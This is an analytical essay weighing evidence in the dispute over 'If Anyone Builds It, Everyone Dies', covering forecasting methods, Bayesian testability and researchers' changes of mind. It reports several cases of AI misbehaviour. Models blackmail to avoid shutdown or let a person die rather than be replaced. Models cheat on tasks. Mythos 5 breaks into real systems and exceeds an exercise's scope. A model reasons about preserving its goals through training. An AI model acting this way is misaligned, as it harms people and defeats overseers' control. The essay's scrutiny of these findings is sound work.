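The appendix does cite six kinds of bad behaviour by AI as evidence. In tests, Claude blackmailed people, and several models chose to let a person die rather than be replaced. Another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update, and chatbots encouraged some users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases. Barnett and colleagues point out that these are all recognisably human failings,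 and that Hitler was human. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but a weaker one to the conclusion, because a human who cheats, flatters and blackmails would also be unsafe to trust with absolute power.

Their most substantive objection is to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour, which makes it more like a brain learning. A child raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. On this view, developers mostly do get what they train for.

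They also doubt that there will be a single point after which correction fails. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to switch off but unable to take over the world, during which people can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will turn on their keepers once grown, however slowly they grow. This argument is weak because a storyteller can give dragons any character.

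Other reviewers also found the evidence lacking. According to the encyclopaedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the book fails to make an evidence-based scientific case. Lawfare's reviewer called the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Only the last is about events that people can observe and learn from.

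### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned the probability estimates themselves in the first version of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound.

One way to support a forecast is to count past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anybody with the same records could check his sums. Another way is to use a reliable model. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither relevant cases nor a reliable model. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people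 might trust if the forecaster had a good record on other questions.

They use a thought experiment to show that even a good forecasting record wouldn't rule out large exaggerations of rare dangers. Two forecasters know the exact probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster would outscore her, we would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

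This argument works for small probabilities but not for very high ones. If someone gives an event a 99.5% chance and it doesn't happen, she loses credit by a factor of 100 relative to someone who said 50%. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failure is a reason to discount his confidence. But Shariatmadari adds that a person can be overconfident and repeatedly wrong about doom and still be right this time.

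Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, and should prefer policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. But they also wrote that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about the same unmeasurable quantity. One of their readers replied that, given the uncertainty, governments should also look for policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

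Another reader noticed that p(doom) depends on what people do about the danger. If astronomers were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because somebody would act on the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid this problem, because their claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods, however likely that is. But nobody can check the claim directly until somebody has built one.

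### How defenders answer

Some of the book's defenders reply that a prediction is testable only against a rival prediction. Suppose two engineers agree that a river will rise all week, but one expects the levee to hold and the other expects it to break. Measurements of the water can refute a third engineer who expected a drought, but they can't show which of the first two is right. Similarly, people who worried about AI made risky predictions when they disagreed with those who thought machines would never become so capable, or would remain passive tools. But their predictions are nearly the same, until the end, as those of someone who also expects very capable AI agents but thinks they will be safe.

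If the book is unfalsifiable in this sense, so is the optimism of Barnett and colleagues. Their claim that developers will keep AI safe by fixing one version after another can't be fully disproved until there is a disaster that nobody can fix.

The defenders are right about the logic, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's confidence. Someone who can't test a claim may still reasonably think it has a 10% or even a 50% chance of being true. Reaching 99.5% from even odds requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 199, and nearly all of that has to come from the book's arguments.

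A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they accept only experimental evidence, even though an argument can also be a good reason to believe something. That is true, and it brings the dispute close to what Fogelin called a deep disagreement. But Yudkowsky and Soares offered their six cases as evidence, so they accept that the behaviour of current AI has some bearing on the question.

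### What good behaviour can show

Suppose an AI with bad aims would behave perfectly until it could take over. Both it and an AI with good aims would pass every safety test, so each pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Even after a million passes, everyone's credence that the AI has bad aims would be unchanged.

This also explains what is wrong with the cookie example. We trust the colleague because we already know that hardly any colleagues are poisoners, and the cookies are almost no evidence either way. We have no earlier superintelligences to base such a judgement on, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 supports neither side, so the critics' conclusion depends on their prior just as much as the book's does.

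A ratio slightly below 1 is much more useful. Suppose an AI with good aims passes every test, while one with bad aims fails 1% of them. Each pass multiplies the odds of bad aims by 0.99. A hundred independent passes would lower someone's probability of bad aims from 50% to 27%, and 500 would lower it to below 1%. But the passes may not be independent. An AI that can recognise a test may pass all 500 for the same reason, and then they give little more evidence than a single pass.

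Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't require an AI to hide anything. They write in the appendix that many different aims could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that these aims would lead to different behaviour in new situations. An AI like this would have no plan to wait, but would start to behave badly once its surroundings became strange enough. Researchers can put today's models in strange surroundings, so the claim that trained friendliness doesn't carry over to new situations is much easier to test than the claim that AIs are biding their time.

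If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail in the six cases as support for their theory, they must also count its absence in a test as evidence against the theory, because under Bayes' rule the possible results of a test can't all support the same theory. The two effects can differ greatly in size. If a test had a 10% chance of revealing blackmail under their theory and a 1% chance under a rival's, blackmail would multiply the odds of their theory against the rival by 10, and its absence would multiply them by 0.91. They can therefore treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't say that good behaviour is no evidence.

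### What each side would have to state in advance

An intermediate claim can make the larger dispute partly testable. Suppose Ann agrees with the book and Bob agrees with its critics. Ann is 95% sure that good behaviour learned in one kind of situation usually fails in a very different kind, while Bob puts the probability at 20%. Both think superintelligence would have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe if this claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

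Researchers then train a model in one setting and observe it in an unfamiliar one. Ann and Bob agree beforehand that good behaviour has a 30% chance of carrying over if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The table gives their probabilities of catastrophe if somebody builds a superintelligence.

| | Ann | Bob | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 86% | 26% | 60 |
| Good behaviour carries over once | 79% | 16% | 63 |
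| It carries over in three independent tests | 43% | 11% | 32 |
| It fails to carry over once | 89% | 61% | 28 |

A single success barely changes Ann's estimate and slightly widens the gap between hers and Bob's. Three successes would halve her estimate, and one failure would more than double Bob's. So they could learn a lot from each other's failed predictions long before anyone built a superintelligence.

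The method fails if either of them reinterprets the result afterwards. Ann could say after three successes that the models were too weak to count, and Bob could say after a failure that the next version will fix it. To prevent this, the book's supporters would have to say beforehand how capable a model must be, and how unfamiliar the setting, for a success to count against them. Its critics would have to say how serious a failure must be, or how many new versions it must survive, before they would stop expecting developers to fix it. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares never agreed to that prediction, so its failure doesn't oblige them to change their view.

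Neither side has published such terms. Several findings from 2026 bear on the dispute, and both sides can cite parts of them as support.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Anthropic's work on blackmail, the first of the book's six cases, comes closest to Ann and Bob's test. In 2025 the company put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

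| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. The AI was trained only to advise people about their dilemmas, but in the test it faced its own dilemma and had to act using software tools. Even so, that training worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases resembling the test. The model also did best on a broader check of its behaviour, where training on cases resembling the test brought no improvement. In other experiments, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate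 of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Critics of the book can point to the advice training, which carried over to a quite different situation, as a good upbringing is supposed to. Supporters can cite the second row, where thousands of examples of the right behaviour barely changed what the model did in nearly identical cases, and may suspect that the training mainly taught the model to recognise tests. The advice training results count as a success in Ann and Bob's sense, and the broader check makes it harder to dismiss them as a trick learned for one test. But the models were small or old, and Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem.

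Their explanation of the blackmail also favours the critics on whether AI is "alien", because it traces the behaviour to a human source. They think Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversation, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. On this account, it treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction.

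Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on dilemmas resembling the test, which brought its rate of blackmail close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from this training. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect good behaviour to fail in this way. Critics would expect later models to do better, as they did after Anthropic adopted the newer kinds of training.

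Neither side had predicted these results in any detail. The comparison with a child's upbringing suggested that some training would carry over, and the comparison with evolution suggested that much of it wouldn't. Both were right, but neither side had said how much would carry over, so a wide range of results would have fit both.

### The break-ins

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company had built exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security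 company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation. When its researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

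Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate case in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A mistaken connection can't explain this case, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

A supporter of the book will point out that Anthropic didn't intend this behaviour, that its tests before release gave no warning of it, and that the company at first believed what the model wrote about itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals and later retracted the statement. A critic of the book will answer that people had told the models to hack something. The models pursued no aims beyond the exercise,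 didn't coordinate with one another and didn't hide what they had done. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The break-ins are evidence for the theory's claim that training gives models tendencies which their developers neither want nor detect. But they are also evidence against the idea that these models were hiding hostile plans until they could win, because a model doing that would be unlikely to expose itself to complete an exercise. Supporters who cite the break-ins therefore weaken the one explanation on which we could learn nothing from good behaviour.

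Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as models that game their tasks for reward. That claim held up fairly well, since Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness. The claim in Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, that language models don't pursue goals and can't act in the world held up less well, since these models worked towards a goal for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

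Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This looks like the gradual improvement that critics expect, although the newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. These rates also don't measure how much harm the misbehavior does. If the rate falls by half while the average harm triples, the expected harm rises by 50%. In *Claude Mythos*, which discusses an earlier model, Mowshowitz repeated Anthropic's warning that a model can be both the best aligned so far and the one whose failures are most dangerous. Critics could therefore be right that misbehavior is becoming rarer even if supporters are right that it is becoming more dangerous.

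### A model that thinks about its training

In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its present actions might affect later training, a behaviour Apollo had not seen before (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training. According to Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!*, this happened in one or two of every thousand runs.

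The examples are rather reassuring in themselves, because the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad aims could reason the same way and behave well in training to keep those aims. Their longer account suggests that this reasoning developed from the model's efforts to work out how it would be graded.

Supporters of the book can reasonably claim to have predicted this. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued years before that a capable agent would try to preserve its goals, and here a model reasoned about doing so without being encouraged to. Critics can answer that it was preserving good goals, as they would expect if training mostly works. Some observers weren't surprised. Mowshowitz asked how a model that knows enough about training could fail to think about it.

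The finding matters most for how people interpret other evidence. If models never thought about training, good behaviour during training would be fairly strong evidence of good aims, because a model with bad aims would have no reason to fake it. Once some models do think about training, good behaviour is weaker evidence. The effect is small so far, since such thinking appears in only one or two runs per thousand, but it would grow if such thinking became common. Neither side has said how common it expects this to become.

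### A low risk for an uncomfortable reason

Anthropic maintains that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with a chain of claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody has noticed. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

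Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

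Both sides expected the risk to be low at this stage. The book's claim is about AIs that could take over, so it is consistent with weaker ones being fairly safe. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over. METR's overall conclusion is therefore almost no evidence for either side.

The reason METR gave is more useful, because limited ability is the one protection sure to disappear as models improve. If Barnett and colleagues are right, outside reviewers should increasingly be able to call the risk low because of what they know about the models' aims, even when the models could do enormous harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, careful reviewers won't be able to do this, however well the models score on tests. The two sides could choose the reviewers and agree on the wording now. A negative result would show that safety work was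 falling behind, and the critics' case depends on that work keeping up. It wouldn't prove that superintelligence will kill everyone.

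## Researchers who changed their minds, and what moved them

Neither side in the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has said what would change its mind. But several prominent people have changed their minds about AI risk since 2012 and explained why. Their explanations help show whether an argument, new evidence or the people around them influenced them most.

### The missing counterargument

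Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. He soon met people who wanted donors to support the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky objected to the institute's plan to work out which goals would make a powerful AI safe and then build an AI with those goals. He thought this had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

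Karnofsky thought "tool" AI would be safer than "agent" AI. A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he complained that the Singularity Institute had ignored the possibility.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that a tool AI also needs a goal, because it has to choose what to tell people. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool might tell him that he will soon die, because it predicts that hearing this will lead him to kill himself, which would end the disease at no cost. People also couldn't check most of the advice. If someone asked the chess program Deep Blue to justify a move, the full answer would include billions of possible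 continuations. Plenty of software also already acts without human approval, such as programs that trade shares within microseconds.

By early 2015 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI, and he explained why the following year. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists those risks first. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, attributes most of the change to something other than debate, although the sequence of clear objections, a detailed reply and a change of mind looks like a success for debate.

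In 2012 he had assumed that any subject this important must have experts. They didn't support the institute, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing it.

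Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, so he would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

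This is sound reasoning for someone who feels unqualified to judge the argument itself. Suppose he had been 80% sure that experts had a strong unpublished objection. Say the chance of seeing no strong objection, even after a famous book had provoked them, was 10% if they had one and 90% if they didn't. Seeing none would then lower his odds that they had one from 4 to 0.44, or from 80% to 31%.

The argument for worrying about AI hardly changed between 2012 and 2014, but Karnofsky learned why experts were silent, which is evidence about the experts more than about AI. His change of mind therefore gives other people little reason to think the argument is correct, except that he looked for a good rebuttal and didn't find one.

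Technical progress also helped change Karnofsky's mind. He had expected tools to be easier to build than agents, and people to be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. The success of deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made him doubt both. Yudkowsky had warned him in a 2012 reply that people might be unable to check a tool's advice, but Karnofsky attributes this part of his change to developments in the field, not to Yudkowsky's reply.

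The influence of Karnofsky's social circle is harder to assess. Over the same years, he came to admire the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worried about AI, and he shared a house with one well-connected member. He calls his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor, but he also writes that his growing respect for the community made him more inclined to trust its arguments. That respect may have been deserved, but it means that his opinion of the people making the argument affected how convincing he found it.

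### Hinton and Bengio after ChatGPT

Hinton spent most of his career trying to make computer models more like the brain, because he assumed the brain worked better. According to TIME (2023), he had a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he realised that digital systems might already be better than the brain and just hadn't reached its size. In May he told a conference that GPT-4's performance had helped change his mind, according to a Computerworld transcript that the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted.

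Hinton's reasons combine an observation with an argument. The University of Toronto summarises them as the rapid progress of language models and the advantage digital systems have because they can be copied and share information. It was already well known that software can be copied, but this alarmed Hinton only once the software seemed to be approaching human intelligence.

Bengio is a clearer case because he describes what he believed beforehand. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but still thought AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and probably so different from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures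 for it.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. The improvement probably came from more computing power and data, without any new principle. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

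Russell's argument had convinced Bengio that superhuman AI would be dangerous if people failed to keep control of it. The new models made this concern urgent. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 1.5%. If new models raise the first estimate to 70%, the overall risk rises to 21% without any new argument about the danger. But without Russell's earlier argument, Bengio might have seen ChatGPT as just an impressive product.

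Bengio also offers a less flattering explanation, writing that he had been "looking the other way" and that it is painful for researchers to think their life's work might do great harm. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His calm in 2019 was reasonable if he was waiting for evidence about timing, but if he was avoiding an unpleasant conclusion, the argument should have changed his mind sooner. His essay supports both readings, and he may not know himself which is right.

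Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to have caused his change of mind about AI risk, though other biases might have.

### Becoming less worried, and not moving at all

Bengio is also a partial example of a researcher who became less worried. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how to solve the problem.

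Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) attributes Bengio's change of mind to his research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. He had become convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" would try only to understand the world and make honest predictions, with no incentive to please or persuade anyone. This is close to the tool AI that Karnofsky wanted in 2012, so Bengio has to answer Yudkowsky's question about how the system decides what to tell people. He has an obvious reason to be hopeful about his own organisation's work, although he knows that work better than most of his critics do.

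Headlines made Bengio's optimism sound broader than it was. In February he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that evidence for them was now appearing. In September AFP (2026) quoted him as saying, "We're losing control." In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. These statements are compatible with his optimism because a safe design helps only if developers use it, and he had said in January that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents. He may have become more hopeful about the technical problem without lowering his estimate of the overall danger.

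LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has seen the same language models they have and remains a sceptic. HotNews.ro reports that he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. In podcast interviews, he has said he expects capability to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their minds either.

They may have reacted differently because they had different reasons for not worrying. Bengio had thought human-level AI was far away, and GPT-4 was strong evidence against that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, factories and governments to change slowly, and LeCun expects people to be able to fix problems as they arise. A better language model is much weaker evidence against either of these expectations, so all four can respond sensibly to the same release and still disagree.

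### Ninety-seven conversations

Famous scientists may not be typical of AI researchers. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

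Gates presented two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. The second was a version of the instrumental convergence argument, that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Of the 91 who responded, 55 called it valid at some point. Those who disagreed mostly said that developers wouldn't give an AI such goals or that people would supervise it.

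Some of the researchers Gates interviewed seem to have changed their minds while talking. Thirty said at some point that AI capable of replacing all human workers would never arrive, yet nine of them also estimated when it might. Of the 58 people whose answers were recorded, 24 said the interview had changed their mind about something. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had, the share would fall from 41% to 25%.

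Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 answered. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new in their work because of it. That is a lot for one conversation, but the question didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. They may have slowly come to accept the argument, or the conversation may have helped them see why they disagreed.

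None of the 13 researchers who had said they might be interested in working on long-term safety later reported taking any new action. Researchers can evidently tell an interviewer that an argument is valid, or even that its subject is interesting, without acting on it.

Field also highlights Gates's finding that these researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. This could be because they find technical arguments clearer or because they trust their colleagues. Field's own survey found that many AI experts still had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so both possibilities matter for anyone hoping to persuade them.

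### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of one evening event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

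In surveys before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

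| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so the better-informed people didn't keep theirs merely because they were already close to 100%. The simplest explanation is that an argument changes people's minds mainly the first time they hear it. Someone who has already taken it into account has no reason to update again, as Bayes' rule implies. The fall among experts comes from only two people, too few to show a trend.

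The study reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. The ratio compares the best-fitting explanation, in which 29 out of 35 changes are upwards, with one in which upward and downward changes are equally likely. It is strong evidence that estimates rose during the evening, but it doesn't show whether they rose for good reasons or whether AI is dangerous.

The study had no comparison group, and Soares is one of its two authors. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. About 31% of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. The organisers also waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the subject. People shaken by the talk might have decided they had known less than they thought, which would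 make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known only a little. After Hanson debated Yudkowsky at Jane Street in 2011, the moderator reported many more undecided people than before. Two events are too few to establish a rule, but newcomers may well become surer after hearing one advocate and less sure after hearing two who disagree. Nobody has reported whether the Harvard audience still held its new views a month later.

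### Why converts are a misleading sample

People's accounts of why they changed their minds are often simpler than the change itself. Karnofsky says his most dramatic update came from *Superintelligence* and its reception, yet he quotes a guess he wrote in June 2014, just before the book came out, that experts' inactivity was unjustified. Hinton credits GPT-4, but TIME dates his realisation to February 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. TIME calls the realisation slow, while Fortune (2023) quotes him saying, "I have suddenly switched my views". None of this suggests dishonesty, since opinions shift over months for many reasons and people later remember the events that make the best explanation.

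Researchers who change their minds also get far more attention than those who don't. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, though Bengio says he never told anyone that. There was no headline in 2019, when he read Russell's book and carried on as before. For more than three years he was among those who had considered the argument and not changed course, and a list of public conversions would have left him out.

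Agreement within a group may come from who joins it, even if nobody yields to social pressure. Suppose 100 people read an argument and it persuades 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 go to work on AI safety, along with 4 of the other 80, then 15 of the 19 safety researchers (79%) accept an argument that persuaded only a fifth of its readers.

Departures can have the opposite effect inside AI companies. AFP reported in September 2026 that employees of major companies had recently resigned with warnings about existential threats. If 20 of a company's 100 employees are worried and half of those 20 resign, the worried share falls from 20% to 11%, though nobody has become more optimistic. Surveys of safety researchers and of company staff could therefore diverge even if nobody changed their mind.

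Social influence can then add to the effect of selection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, both sceptics and concerned participants treated changes of mind among experts they trusted as highly informative. That is reasonable if each expert reaches a conclusion independently, but experts also learn from one another. When Bengio explained why human-level AI would soon become superhuman, he credited a talk in which Hinton pointed out that computers can exchange knowledge far faster than people can.

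Suppose a respected researcher is three times as likely to become worried if the danger is serious as if it isn't. Two independent conversions would then multiply an observer's odds that the danger is serious by 9. If one researcher had simply followed the other, the two conversions together would multiply those odds by only 3. The multiplier for Hinton's and Bengio's conversions falls somewhere in between, because each man had his own reasons but both were responding to the same models and one had learned from the other.
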